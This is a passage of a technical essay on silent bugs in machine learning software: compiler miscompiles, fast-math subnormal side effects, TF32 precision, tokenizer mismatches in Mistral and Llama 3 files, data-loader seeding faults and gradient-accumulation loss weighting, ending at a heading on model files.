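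None of the tools caught a graph bug. They usually run a compiled model once and compare its output with that of the uncompiled model. Detecting four of the graph bugs required a different procedure, such as running the model several times. The other 11 involved features that the tools rarely put in their test programs, such as ordinary Python control logic or changes to PyTorch's global settings.

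The tools did better with operator bugs but still missed about half. For 13 of the 16 they missed, at least one tool had tested the right operation but with the wrong input values or settings. A coverage report that lists the tested operations could therefore look good even if the tests missed many bugs in them.

The 33.8% is the share of known bugs that the tools rediscovered. Li and colleagues ran the tools with their default settings and did not count other bugs the tools might have found, so the tools may be more useful in practice than the figure suggests. But their complete failure on graph bugs is strong evidence of a gap.

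To fill part of this gap, Li and colleagues built AlignGuard. A language model reads an old bug's report, its fix and the researchers' classification of it, then writes rules for changing existing tests to cover similar situations. A second model applies the rules to 341 tests from PyTorch's test suite. AlignGuard then checks whether the compiled and uncompiled results agree within a tolerance, so it can't find an error that occurs in both versions. People check the failures to remove false alarms and duplicates.

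AlignGuard found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, marked 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 by the time the paper appeared. All three graph bugs arose because the compiled and uncompiled versions generated random numbers differently. Roune describes a similar idea from an earlier project, a fuzzer that made existing tests more complicated without changing the correct answer. It turned one test into about 20 and found many bugs in a compiler whose team already had people working only on tests.

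### The compilers beneath the compiler

The code that torch.compile generates for an NVIDIA GPU still has to go through ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler. In May 2026, Justin Lebar, who had worked on machine learning compilers at Google and OpenAI, used AI agents to write a fuzzer for ptxas, which generated random programs and checked whether compilation had changed what they did. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) reports that in three days the fuzzer found 40 programs that ptxas compiled incorrectly, and about 80 within another week or so. Several of these errors may come from the same bug.

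The fuzzer found bugs in AMD's GPU compiler at about the same rate. Lebar reported the results to both companies, and AMD had fixed five of the bugs by the end of May. AMD's compiler is open source, so users can apply a fix immediately or write their own. Users of ptxas have to wait for NVIDIA because they only have the compiled program.

Lebar also had agents read the source code of LLVM, a collection of compiler software that AMD's compiler uses. They reported a possible bug every four minutes in the AMD part, and nearly two a minute in the part for ordinary PC processors. The search cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. Lebar had checked only about 30 of the reports. Some were wrong, and the real bugs were less severe on average than those the fuzzer had found.

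One of them was serious, though. LLVM could split an atomic write, which other threads must see as a single step, into two ordinary writes. Another thread might then read a half-written value, so the compiler could add a race condition to correct parallel code. Such a fault is very hard for a fuzzer to find because the program usually gives the right result.

The number of bugs does not measure how often these compilers damage real models, because random test programs can contain combinations of instructions that no model uses. But Lebar found that many of the programs that failed with ptxas came down to fairly ordinary instruction sequences, so at least some of the bugs could plausibly affect normal code.

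### A fast-math option that changed other programs

Five of the leftover bugs in the torch.compile study came from settings that PyTorch passed to other compilers. One setting turned on "unsafe" mathematical shortcuts in GCC, which made compiled and uncompiled models round differently. Until recently, the same family of settings could also change the results of code compiled without them.

The problem concerned subnormal numbers, the values closest to zero in a floating-point format. In 32-bit arithmetic they run from about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Older processors can be very slow to handle them, so CPUs have a mode that treats them as zero. When programmers built a shared library with GCC's or Clang's fast-math option, the compiler added startup code that switched this mode on for the entire program that loaded the library.

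Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist who blogs as moyix, described the effect in *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* (2022). While loading a language model from Hugging Face's Transformers library, Dolan-Gavitt saw a warning from NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, that the smallest subnormal number was zero. Dolan-Gavitt tested the program's 158 shared libraries one by one and traced the warning to gevent, a networking library with no need for unusual arithmetic.

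Its developers had used the -Ofast option, which sounds like a general request for speed but also turns on fast-math. They knew about the problem and had added a second option to turn fast-math off, but it had no effect when -Ofast was present.

Dolan-Gavitt then scanned the compiled files for 64-bit Linux in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Of about 2.4 million shared libraries, 5,830 contained the startup code. They came from only 49 packages, including a data structure library and a tool for reporting performance statistics. Several had probably copied their build settings from gevent. More than 2,500 other packages could bring the altered arithmetic into a program through their dependencies. The affected packages had at least 9.7 million downloads in 30 days.

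This is a good measure of how far the setting could spread, but not of the harm it did. Most programs never produce numbers that small. The mode also applied only to the CPU, so it didn't change arithmetic on GPUs, where most large models train. Some numerical methods may fail to converge without subnormal numbers, but Dolan-Gavitt did not identify a model that had trained badly for this reason.

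A clear case of damage came a year later, outside machine learning. The encryption library libsodium began using -Ofast by default in version 1.0.19. After the Linux distribution NixOS adopted that version, tests for several unrelated programs began to fail because the programs got different values when they converted numbers to text and back (trofi, 2023, *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects*). One was the Bitcoin server, which did not call libsodium and loaded it only through another library. Libsodium's developers restored the earlier setting.

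### What has changed since

The compilers no longer do this by default. GCC 13 stopped adding the startup code to shared libraries (release note in GCC's *Don't add crtfastmath.o for -shared*). Clang's developers made the same change in April 2024 with LLVM's *Disable FTZ/DAZ when compiling shared libraries by default* (2024), which also let programmers choose the behavior explicitly. Clang 19 then deprecated -Ofast. *Ofast deprecation clarifications* (Ballman, 2024) quotes the release note, which calls the option "somewhat misleading" as an optimization level. The test suite for gevent now includes a check for the effect, but the check does not work perfectly on every system, according to a comment there.

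Some of the problem remains. Building the main program with fast-math can still affect every library it loads. Their developers seldom test them under these conditions, as trofi points out. Old package files also keep the startup code until someone rebuilds them with a newer compiler.

It was also unclear who should protect users in the meantime. In *Gevent breaks floating point subnormals*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant assumed the problem was not serious enough for the Python interpreter to intervene, and wondered whether having the interpreter change CPU settings would be any better than having a library do it. In *DSO created with -ffast-math breaks Java floating-point arithmetic* (2022), Java's developers discussed which processor settings Java should guard, and one proposed covering only changes that were likely and would silently corrupt results.

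NumPy's warning was the only integrity check that worked in Dolan-Gavitt's case. NumPy tested a basic property of the arithmetic, so it could detect the change regardless of which library had caused it. Many users had presumably seen the same warning and ignored it, because it appeared while a package was loading and their programs kept running.

Errors with very small numbers still turn up. Davidoff reported in *Bug in fmaf* (August 2026) that musl, a standard C library common in small Linux systems, rounded some subnormal results of the fmaf function incorrectly. The function multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once. Musl does this in software for processors that can't do it in hardware, and Davidoff found the error by comparing musl's result with that of a processor that can. The two results differed by the smallest possible step, so the error is likely to affect few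 programs.

Developers have also started using AI to look for errors in numerical libraries. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built an agent that reads a Python library, works out properties that its functions should have, and tests them on generated inputs. For example, it might check that a sorting function never loses an item. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and the maintainers have fixed several. Its reports still need human review. In a trial on 100 popular packages, 56% of the reports described real bugs, and only 32% described bugs that the researchers thought worth reporting to the maintainers.

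### TF32, a documented loss of precision

XLA's default setting at Anthropic gave some operations more precision than the program specified. From version 1.7, released in 2020, through version 1.11, PyTorch by default allowed NVIDIA's Ampere and later GPUs to multiply 32-bit matrices in TF32, a less precise format.

TF32 covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but uses only the first 10 of the 23 bits in each input's fraction, so each input keeps about three significant decimal digits instead of seven. The GPU still adds up the products in 32 bits and returns ordinary 32-bit numbers, so checking the number format does not reveal the lost precision. PyTorch's notes on numerical accuracy warn that even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, may change its values slightly.

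A researcher who moved a program from an older GPU to an Ampere one could get less accurate results without changing a line or seeing a warning, even though no code was faulty and PyTorch documented the setting. The rounding error in a single input could be hundreds of times larger than PyTorch's standard tolerance for 32-bit numbers. A test that compared the new results with the old ones within that tolerance could easily have failed, and its author would have had to work out that a setting, not a bug, was the cause.

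The loss of precision matters little for most neural networks. According to PyTorch's notes, they generally converge as well with TF32 as with full 32-bit arithmetic, and TF32 is much faster. Scientific calculations and careful comparisons between models are more sensitive to this loss. PyTorch 1.12, released in 2022, turned TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication but left it on for convolutions, the main operation in many image models.

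## Tokenizers: the same text split differently

Rounding can't change token numbers, so two implementations of a tokenizer should produce identical tokens from the same text and settings. But programmers have rewritten the tokenizers of popular models for several programs, and these implementations sometimes produce different tokens. Nothing crashes, because the model still receives valid tokens that usually spell the right text.

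### How a tokenizer works

Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes tokenization in stages. Normalization standardizes the text, for example by making every letter lowercase, though some tokenizers skip this step. A splitting pattern then cuts the text into chunks, such as words, numbers and punctuation marks.

The next stage turns each chunk into tokens. In byte pair encoding, the developers start from single characters or bytes, find the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merge it into a new piece. They repeat this many thousands of times. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, then looks up each resulting piece's number in the vocabulary.

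Finally, the tokenizer adds special tokens, which mark points such as the start of the text or the end of a user's message. A decoder turns the model's token numbers back into text.

The tokenizer merges within one chunk at a time, so the splitting pattern limits which tokens can appear. Suppose a vocabulary has a token for every number from 0 to 999. A pattern that keeps up to three digits together splits 12345 into two tokens, 123 and 45. A pattern that separates every digit produces five tokens. Both sequences decode to the same text, 12345.

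The model receives only the token numbers, however, so its input is different. If 123 was always one token in its training text, the model was rarely trained on 1, 2 and 3 as separate tokens at the start of a longer number. Its training text included single digits elsewhere, and most of the sentence is unaffected, so it can still write fluently and often correctly. It is likely to make more mistakes where exact digits or spelling matter, but the people who reported the faults below rarely measured how many more.

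### The Mistral splitting pattern

The French company Mistral AI has its own tokenizer library, mistral-common. Many people instead load its models through Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running language models, which reads a separate tokenizer file. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reported that this file contained the wrong splitting pattern for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503.

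The wrong pattern kept up to three digits together, while the correct one separates them. The correct pattern also splits a word where lowercase changes to uppercase, as often happens in computer code, but the wrong one did not. The wrong pattern also had a rule for English contractions such as "don't". When the word "The" appeared in single quotation marks, this rule matched the opening mark and the T as a contraction, so Transformers produced the tokens "T" and "he" instead of "The".

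Mistral showed the fault by comparing the two libraries' output. Fewer than 1% of tokens differed. The digit rule probably caused few of these differences. A vocabulary built from separated digits would contain no token such as 123, so the digits would stay separate whichever pattern the tokenizer used.

Even a small difference can matter to people who trained the model further through Transformers, because they trained it on the wrong tokens. Mistral expects the effect to shrink during this training but says these models may perform worse and take longer to converge. It gave no benchmark figures. Correcting the tokenizer may not be enough to restore these models, since they have partly adapted to the wrong splits.

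In *CVST Tokenizer Badger*, pandora-s added a notice to a model's page recommending mistral-common and warning that Mistral's team had not tested the Transformers tokenizer.

A user had found a similar fault in an earlier model, Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407. Transformers then had two versions of many tokenizers, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust. According to *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, the user decoded four tokens into text and tokenized it again. The fast version returned the original four tokens, but the slow one returned 11 because it used an old splitting pattern. Hugging Face acknowledges that disagreements between slow and fast versions caused "subtle bugs", although it had a growing set of tests comparing them.

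Transformers 4.57.2 included the repair for the newer Mistral models, according to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.57.2*. Hugging Face's *Releases* dates that version to November 24, 2025. A day later, Hugging Face released 4.57.3 to correct a typo related to the patch and a bug in loading models from local files. It apologized that its automatic tests had missed the problem and planned to withdraw 4.57.2.

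Transformers also began warning users to turn on the corrected pattern. The warning appeared for unrelated models too, and one person using a Llama 3 tokenizer complained of seeing it a few thousand times. Users have good reason to ignore a warning that is so often wrong. In April 2026, Transformers 5.6.0 made the patch skip models from other families, according to its *release notes*. NewReleases' *Release v5.6.0* also lists a fix for an error that the patch itself had raised.

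Affected tokenizers were still circulating in July 2026, when Toke(n)icer (2025), an independent package that repairs tokenizers as it loads them, added an automatic fix for the Mistral pattern.

### Llama 3 files

The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, has its own tokenizer code and file format. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, people converted it to this format. The converted files did not record which splitting pattern the model needed, so the program used a default pattern.

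Later that month ggerganov (2024), the founder of llama.cpp, worked on a fix, *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization (#6920)*, which built on earlier work for DeepSeek's coding models. The merged change added support for Llama 3's pattern, tests for how the program tokenizes numbers, and a field in the file to identify the pattern.

Updating llama.cpp did not add the missing field to old files. In *May need reconversion*, concedo told users that all Llama 3 models might need converting and compressing again. The updated program displayed a warning when it loaded a file without the field. The warning, which smcleod quoted in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, included the line "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" but did not indicate by how much.

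Some users kept finding problems with the Llama 3 pattern. In *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix?*, people exchanged ways to replace it by hand. One had checked the replacement only with a "fingerprint", an expected output that appeared once the pattern was right. A later change to llama.cpp, *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens (#8228)*, corrected how the program tokenized HTML tags and runs of spaces for Google's Gemma models, and required users to convert their files again.

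A different fault in Transformers affected Llama 3's output text. A cleanup step in the library deleted spaces before punctuation marks. The developers had designed it for tokenizers of around 2019, whose decoded text had unwanted spaces there. Llama 3's tokens already include the right spaces, so the step removed spaces that belonged in the text. For example, it changed the programming expression "x != y" to "x!= y".

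*fix: set clean_up_tokenization_spaces to false*, a proposed correction to Meta's files, traces the problem to a setting omitted by the code that converted Llama 3's tokenizer. The files therefore took on Transformers' default, which was to clean up spaces. Hugging Face changed the default in September 2024, but the published files kept the old value.

Users had been reporting the problem since May 2024, and a Hugging Face maintainer agreed that the cleanup should be turned off. But in the proposal's tests, every version of Transformers from April 2024 through March 2026 produced wrong text. The correction takes one line in each file. The author submitted it for 24 of Meta's models and 13 popular derivatives, and counted about 170 more affected models. Transformers' fix changed the conversion code, which stops new conversions from repeating the error but does not alter files already published.

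A missing space does little harm in most answers, and many programming languages would read both versions of the expression the same way. But the missing space could lower a score if an evaluation harness compares the output with an answer key character by character. People knew about the fault, but it still lasted a long time, probably because fixing it depended on Meta, Hugging Face and everyone who had copied the files.

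### Duplicate tokens and saved settings

Chat models take a conversation in a fixed layout, with special tokens that show who wrote each message. A chat template produces this layout and usually includes the token that marks the start of the text. If a program applies the template and then tokenizes the result with the usual settings, the tokenizer may add a second start token.

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that duplicated special tokens hurt a model's performance, though it doesn't quantify the harm. It tells programmers to turn off automatic special tokens when they tokenize text that a template has already formatted. A user, irvingjr, reported a duplicated start token in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* and noted that a trainer in TRL, a library for fine-tuning language models, also had automatic special tokens turned on. The mistake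 can therefore occur in training as well as in use. It produces no error message because the duplicate is a valid token in a valid position.

A setting in a tokenizer file can also remove most of a long prompt. In August 2026, the company Unsloth published a compressed version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark* (2026), a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the model's tokenizer file cut every input to at most 2,048 tokens, while the server's advertised limit was 262,144. Large images caused an error, because one image could take up more than 2,048 tokens. Long text prompts lost the excess without a warning.

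The user who wrote the post found the cause by comparing the file with Qwen's original, which had no limit. Unsloth's version of the previous model had a limit of 16,384. After removing the limit from the new file, the user sent a 7,573-token prompt and asked for the last word before the question, and the model answered correctly. This simple test checks whether the whole prompt arrives, without requiring access to the tokenizer.

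The image errors probably shortened the search. The title of a user's report on the page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* mentions only images. A reader of the forum post had given up on Unsloth's version of the previous model after disappointing results, and now wondered whether the limit explained some of those results.

*Why this checkpoint exists* (2026), which accompanies another compressed version of the same model, explains how such a limit can get into a file. During compression, developers run sample text through the model, often shortening the text to save time. Transformers stores the length limit in the tokenizer, so saving the tokenizer afterward writes the limit to the file. The developer of this version had previously encountered this problem, with a limit of 512 tokens, and now copies the original tokenizer files and checks that they contain no limit before publishing.

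### Security flaws in tokenizer code

Servers pass text from strangers through the tokenizer before it reaches the model, so a programming error there can become a security flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes such a flaw in llama.cpp. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities.) The tokenizer's code mixed signed and unsigned integers when comparing sizes, which could make it write past the end of a block of memory. The entry lists the flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10, and the developers fixed it in version b5721.

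Transformers' *Fix exploitable regexes in Nougat and GPTSan/GPTJNeoXJapanese (#36121)* replaced some of the library's search patterns with more efficient ones, because certain text could make the old ones take an extremely long time. An attacker could use such text to make a program too slow to use, which is a form of denial of service. Both flaws threaten the computer that runs the model more than the accuracy of its answers.

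### What hashes and comparisons can establish

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If a tokenizer file's hash matches the one its developer published, nobody has altered the file since then. Checking the hash is a good defense against tampering, but it would not have revealed the faults in the Mistral, Llama 3 or Unsloth files, because the published files were wrong.

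A different hash doesn't prove that a file is faulty, either. Unsloth's tokenizer file differed from Qwen's in several other fields, and its settings used a newer format, so the user who discovered the limit changed only that field instead of copying the whole original file.

llama.cpp also uses hashes to identify how a tokenizer splits text. When developers add support for a new model, the script *convert-hf-to-gguf-update* tokenizes a test text with the model's original tokenizer and hashes the result, so that the converter can recognize the splitting pattern. In June 2024, a user reported in llama.cpp's issue list (2024) that Llama 3 8B seemed to share a hash with another model and had received that model's label. The developers had not confirmed the report, but such a match is possible because the method can only distinguish tokenizers that split the test text differently.

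Comparing token numbers over many texts gives much stronger evidence. In July 2026, somebody proposed a standard tokenizer file for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to replace the custom code. A reviewer on the *Kimi-K3* page compared the two on 1,016 strings, including English, Chinese, computer code and random characters, and found no mismatch in the token numbers.

The reviewer still advised against making the new tokenizer the default. It had no chat template, so formatting a conversation failed with an error. It also silently ignored a setting that makes the tokenizer treat control markers in a user's message as ordinary text. Without that protection, text from a user or a tool could contain tokens that the model reads as part of the conversation's structure. The comparison of 1,016 strings had included control markers but had not used that setting.

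A comparison also needs a trustworthy reference. Two programs that read the same faulty Mistral file would agree on every token, and only a comparison with mistral-common showed that both were wrong. The best reference is the tokenizer the developers used in training, but outsiders can't always tell which of several published versions that was.

Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library replaced most pairs of slow and fast tokenizers with a single version, which removed one source of disagreement and the need for tests that compared the pairs. In February, *Auto detect wrong mapping models* (ArthurZucker, 2026) listed faults that the library's maintainers "did not catch", including a missing splitting step in the tokenizer for Gemma and a missing table of character conversions that T5 models need. Related work merged in March added a script that compares two tokenizers on multilingual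 text and code.

In October 2026 Toke(n)icer added a repair for another fault of this kind. Llama-3-style models, including some from DeepSeek, had lost the space before every word when users loaded them from a local folder. The saved tokenizer file was correct, but Transformers had rebuilt the tokenizer with the splitting rule of an older Llama model. Checking the file's hash would therefore have missed the error, but tokenizing one sentence and comparing the result with the file's own rules would have exposed it.

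## Data loaders and batching: repeated random numbers and misweighted losses

Even if the tokenizer works correctly, a training program can mishandle examples when it loads them, batches them or averages their losses. Two such faults spread widely through public code. One made data loaders apply the same random changes to different examples, and the other gave some tokens several times the weight of others. Someone had reported each fault about three years before most users heard of it.

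### Why parallel workers need separate random states

PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025) describes the usual kind of data loader. The main program shuffles the list of examples and sends their position numbers to several worker processes. Each worker reads its examples, makes any changes the programmer specified, and combines them into a batch. The workers run in parallel so that the GPU doesn't have to wait for data.

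Many programs alter their examples at random, which is called augmentation. A program might crop each image at a random place or flip half of the images, so that the model rarely trains on exactly the same image twice and is less likely to memorize it. The random numbers come from a generator, a formula that turns an internal state into a number and a new state. Programmers choose the starting state with a number called a seed. Two generators that start in the same state produce the same sequence of numbers.

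On Linux, PyTorch normally started each worker by copying the main program's memory, including the state of NumPy's random number generator. PyTorch gave each worker different seeds for its own generator and Python's built-in one but did not reseed NumPy's, so all the workers began with the same NumPy state. The fault did not occur on Windows, which starts each worker as a new program.

### Identical augmentations in public code

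Tanel Pärnamaa drew attention to the problem in April 2021 with a small demonstration in which four workers loaded a dataset of NumPy random numbers in batches of two. The first four batches, one from each worker, were identical. The next four differed from the first four but were again identical to one another.

The random numbers also repeated from one pass through the data to the next. PyTorch normally shuts down the workers at the end of each pass and starts new ones, which copied the main program's NumPy state again. That state was unchanged unless the main program had used NumPy's generator in the meantime. Adding the worker's number to the seed, an obvious fix, gave each worker different numbers, but each still repeated its own numbers on every pass.

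In real training the repetition is much harder to see, because the workers apply the same crop to different images. The loader also shuffles the images before each pass, so an image often gets a different crop the next time. The model trains on less variety than the programmer intended, but still some, which is probably why training seemed normal.

To find out how common the mistake was, Pärnamaa downloaded more than 100,000 GitHub repositories that imported PyTorch. Pärnamaa then kept only the projects that defined their own dataset, used NumPy's random numbers with several workers, and were simple enough for a program to analyze. Over 95% of these contained the mistake. The figure doesn't apply to PyTorch projects in general, since many never use NumPy's generator in a loader, and Pärnamaa did not say how many projects were kept.

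The affected code included projects from NVIDIA and PyTorch's own tutorial on custom datasets, which cropped pictures of faces at random. OpenAI's code for a paper on image generation added the same noise to different images. The official code for MelGAN, a model that generates audio, varied the loudness of its recordings but used the same levels in every worker.

The harm is much less clear. Pärnamaa had made the mistake in their own project and saw a significant improvement after fixing it, but gave no figures. Pärnamaa thought the effect on other projects could be minimal or severe. The survey examined source code and did not retrain any models, so it is good evidence of how often programmers made the mistake but very little evidence of how much it harmed their models.

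Some people objected that this was not a bug. *The quest for prng* (2021) points out that PyTorch's documentation warned about identical random numbers and explained how to set the seeds, so the loader was working as designed. A user had raised the issue with PyTorch's developers in 2018. In a May 2020 exchange reproduced by Lightrun (2020), a developer of the medical imaging library MONAI called it a "known issue" and posted a few lines of code to fix it. But the documentation's warning wasn't enough, since PyTorch's own tutorial contained the mistake.

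### What PyTorch changed

Since version 1.9, released in June 2021, PyTorch has given each data-loading worker its own NumPy seed by default. The release notes illustrate the change with two workers that each load two examples. In version 1.8.1, both workers drew the random numbers 340 and 7512, and both drew them again on the second pass. In version 1.9, the two passes produced eight different numbers.

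Python's built-in random number generator and NumPy's use the same algorithm, so giving both the same seed would have made them produce the same sequence. PyTorch's developers therefore made a follow-up change that calculates a separate seed for NumPy. They also noted that many other libraries have their own random number generators and may need a more general solution.

Current versions of PyTorch seed NumPy in each worker, so the fault in Pärnamaa's demonstration no longer occurs, but related faults still can. PyTorch's documentation warns that other libraries may start with the same seed in every worker. The new default resets only NumPy's shared generator, so if a dataset creates a separate generator and stores it before the workers start, each worker can still receive an identical copy. MONAI fixed a problem of this kind by resetting the stored state in every worker.

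Training on several GPUs can also cause random numbers to repeat. Each GPU usually has its own main program and set of workers, and programmers often give all the main programs the same seed to make a run repeatable. The first worker on every GPU could then start in the same state. The training library Lightning avoids this by including the GPU's process number when it calculates each seed, according to Lightning AI's source code.

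PyTorch has since added workers that run as threads inside one process and share its memory. PyTorch's *torch.random* describes a function that gives each of these threads its own random number generator, but augmentation code has to call the function.

### Gradient accumulation and the weight of a token

The second fault concerned gradient accumulation, a way to train on batches that are too large for a GPU's memory. The program splits the batch into mini-batches, computes the gradients for one mini-batch at a time, adds them up, and changes the weights only after the last one. The result should be the same as if the whole batch had fit in memory, apart from rounding.

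A language model's loss is normally an average over all the tokens it has to predict. Texts differ in length, so programs fill the shorter ones with padding tokens and leave these out of the average. Two mini-batches with the same number of texts can therefore contain very different numbers of non-padding tokens. Many training libraries averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, as if every mini-batch had the same number of non-padding tokens.

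Suppose one mini-batch has 2 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0, and another has 8 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. Averaging the two means gives (4.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.5. But the total loss is 2 × 4.0 + 8 × 1.0 = 16 over 10 tokens, so the correct average is 1.6.

| Mini-batch | Tokens | Mean loss | Total loss | Weight per token, averaging the means | Correct weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4.0 | 8 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
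| Second | 8 | 1.0 | 8 | 1/16 | 1/10 |

In general, if mini-batch k has a total loss of S_k over m_k tokens, and there are G mini-batches, the two calculations are

correct loss = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

faulty loss = (S₁/m₁ + S₂/m₂ + … + S_G/m_G) / G

The gradients are weighted the same way as the losses, so the fault changed what the model learned as well as the reported loss. In the example, each token in the short mini-batch has four times as much influence on the model as each token in the long one.

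### How the fault came to light

In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Daniel and Michael Han credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. The Hans develop Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning language models. They trained with an overall batch size of 16, divided in different ways, from one mini-batch of 16 texts to 16 mini-batches of one. The loss curves should have matched, but the loss was higher with more mini-batches.

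When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, the curves matched, which suggested that the averaging caused the gap. Rounding had been a popular explanation, since the program adds many gradients together, but other researchers had already found the same gap when they added the gradients in 32-bit precision.

They also checked whether the fault changed the trained weights. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, and measured its distance from one trained on full batches. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches increased. They attributed 0.0068 of the distance to rounding. The fault did change the weights, but the post gives no benchmark scores to show whether the resulting model was any worse.

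The post's proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length, as the two mini-batches in the example above do. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be lower. If the 2 tokens had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 8 tokens a mean of 4.0, the faulty average would still be 2.5, but the correct one would be 3.4. The loss may have been higher in the Hans' experiments because short texts give a model less context, which tends to make their tokens harder to predict.

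### How far it spread and how developers fixed it

Daniel Han wrote on Reddit, as danielhanchen (2024), that "most trainers" had calculated gradient accumulation incorrectly. Hugging Face's trainers, which many people use for fine-tuning, were among them. The same mistake can occur when a program averages over GPUs that received different numbers of tokens, so larger runs could also have had it. Nobody has published a count of the affected models.

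The Hans' post seems to overstate the problem when it says that everyone's training was harmed, including pretraining. If every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, the two formulas give the same result. Developers often pack pretraining text into blocks of equal length, which removes most of the difference. The difference can be much larger in fine-tuning on questions and answers of varying length, with one or two examples per mini-batch.

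The mistake was easy to make because averaging looked right. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the averaging was wrong. Someone replied that it was the natural extension of a loss already averaged over the batch.

Some people still defended the old behavior after the Hans' post. In a Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, the user xcodevn called it a feature, saying that it gave every example equal weight while the fix gave every token equal weight. Another user, oergiR, replied that weighting tokens equally follows from trying to maximize the probability of the data. Equal weight for each example can be a reasonable goal, but the old code achieved it only when each mini-batch held a single example. With larger mini-batches, an example's weight depended on which other examples shared its mini-batch, and so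 partly on how much memory the GPU had.

Unsloth released a fix with the post on October 15, 2024, and reported two days later that it had worked with Hugging Face to correct that company's trainers. The fix counts the tokens in all the mini-batches first, then divides the total loss by that number. imjonse, a commenter in the same Hacker News discussion, noted that Transformers keeps a separate copy of much of its code for each model, so developers had to apply the fix model by model.

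According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the trainer now counts the tokens the model has to predict and passes this count to the loss function. The count leaves out the first token of each text because nothing comes before it. A custom loss function has to accept the count and divide by it. Otherwise, the trainer divides by the number of mini-batches, and if the custom function returns an average, the old weighting comes back without an error message.

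The loss can also be wrong because two libraries both correct it. In November 2025, *fix qwen3 vl gradient accumulation* (mmathew23, 2025) reported that Unsloth already scaled the loss for Qwen3-VL and some other models, and that a setting in Transformers 4.57 caused it to be divided again. With eight mini-batches, the loss would have been eight times too small. After the fix, the training loss was again in line with the evaluation loss, which suggests that comparing the two would have exposed the error.

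### Bugs that a test of the model cannot reach

Programmers often test a new model on its own before training it. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that runs 18 such tests on a PyTorch model and a single batch, usually in about a second. On 191 models not used to develop it, the library detected 78% of the bugs that Gwardys inserted.

One of the tests replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for the other examples stay the same. GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm, failed. Its code matched information from one image with parts of another, so its prediction for an image depended on which others were in the batch. Gwardys fixed this by changing one function call. Several language models in Hugging Face's library ignored the setting that marks padding, so the padding could change their predictions.

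The library could not catch most real bugs. Gwardys looked at 28 PyTorch cases that other researchers had reproduced from questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Thirteen stopped the program with an error and six were questions rather than bugs, which left nine silent bugs. Six of the nine were in code around the model. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and their labels separately, so they no longer matched.

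Gwardys also examined 18 silent errors published with TrainCheck, a tool that checks training runs against rules learned from healthy ones. A model test could not have caught 15 of them, including one in which workers shared a NumPy seed. Other causes among the 15 included faulty data transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs and mistakes in distributed training. Across the two collections, a model test could not have caught 21 of 27 silent bugs. Gwardys could reproduce five of the other six, and the library flagged all five.

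Both samples are small, and neither is random. One comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers post about problems they have noticed, and the other from a project that was looking for errors in whole training runs. The 21 bugs also have many different causes, so they don't show that data loaders are especially unreliable. But they are good evidence that a model can pass all its tests and still train badly.

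A review found that early versions of Gwardys' library set and restored the state of PyTorch's random number generator but did neither for NumPy's.

### Testing the loader and the loss

Recording which examples the model receives, and in what order, is an integrity check that takes little extra work. The main program usually chooses the order anyway, so it can write the position numbers to a file. The record would show whether the loader had skipped or repeated examples. Repetition is a particular risk when the data come as a stream, because PyTorch gives each worker a copy of the whole dataset and the programmer must divide the work. According to PyTorch's documentation, careless use will often duplicate data. A stream has no position numbers, so each example would need its own identifier.

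Such a record would not have revealed the NumPy fault, since the workers loaded the right examples. Hashing the finished batches would probably have missed it too, because two different pictures have different hashes even if the program crops them at the same place. Hashes can detect a loader that mixes up inputs and labels, if a program hashes each input together with its label before and after loading, with augmentation turned off. Comparing the hashes from two runs can also confirm that both used the same data in the same order, which is useful for security because researchers have studied reordering as an attack.

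The NumPy fault is easy to see if the loader processes the same image many times with several workers. The crops should vary, so a repeated sequence would stand out. Comparing runs with different numbers of workers is less informative. In *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user explains that the random crops change with the number of workers, which alone can make the results differ.

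Programmers can also look for missing seeds when they review code. A rule published by Network Perspective fails any change that adds a loader with several workers to a program meant to be reproducible, unless the programmer has set the workers' seeds.

One test of gradient accumulation is to divide a fixed set of examples in different ways and compare the results. The loss and gradients should be the same each time, within a tolerance for rounding. The Hans' experiment was a longer version of this test. The examples must differ in length, because the faulty formula gives the right answer when all the lengths are equal.

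## Model files: from code execution on loading to altered contents

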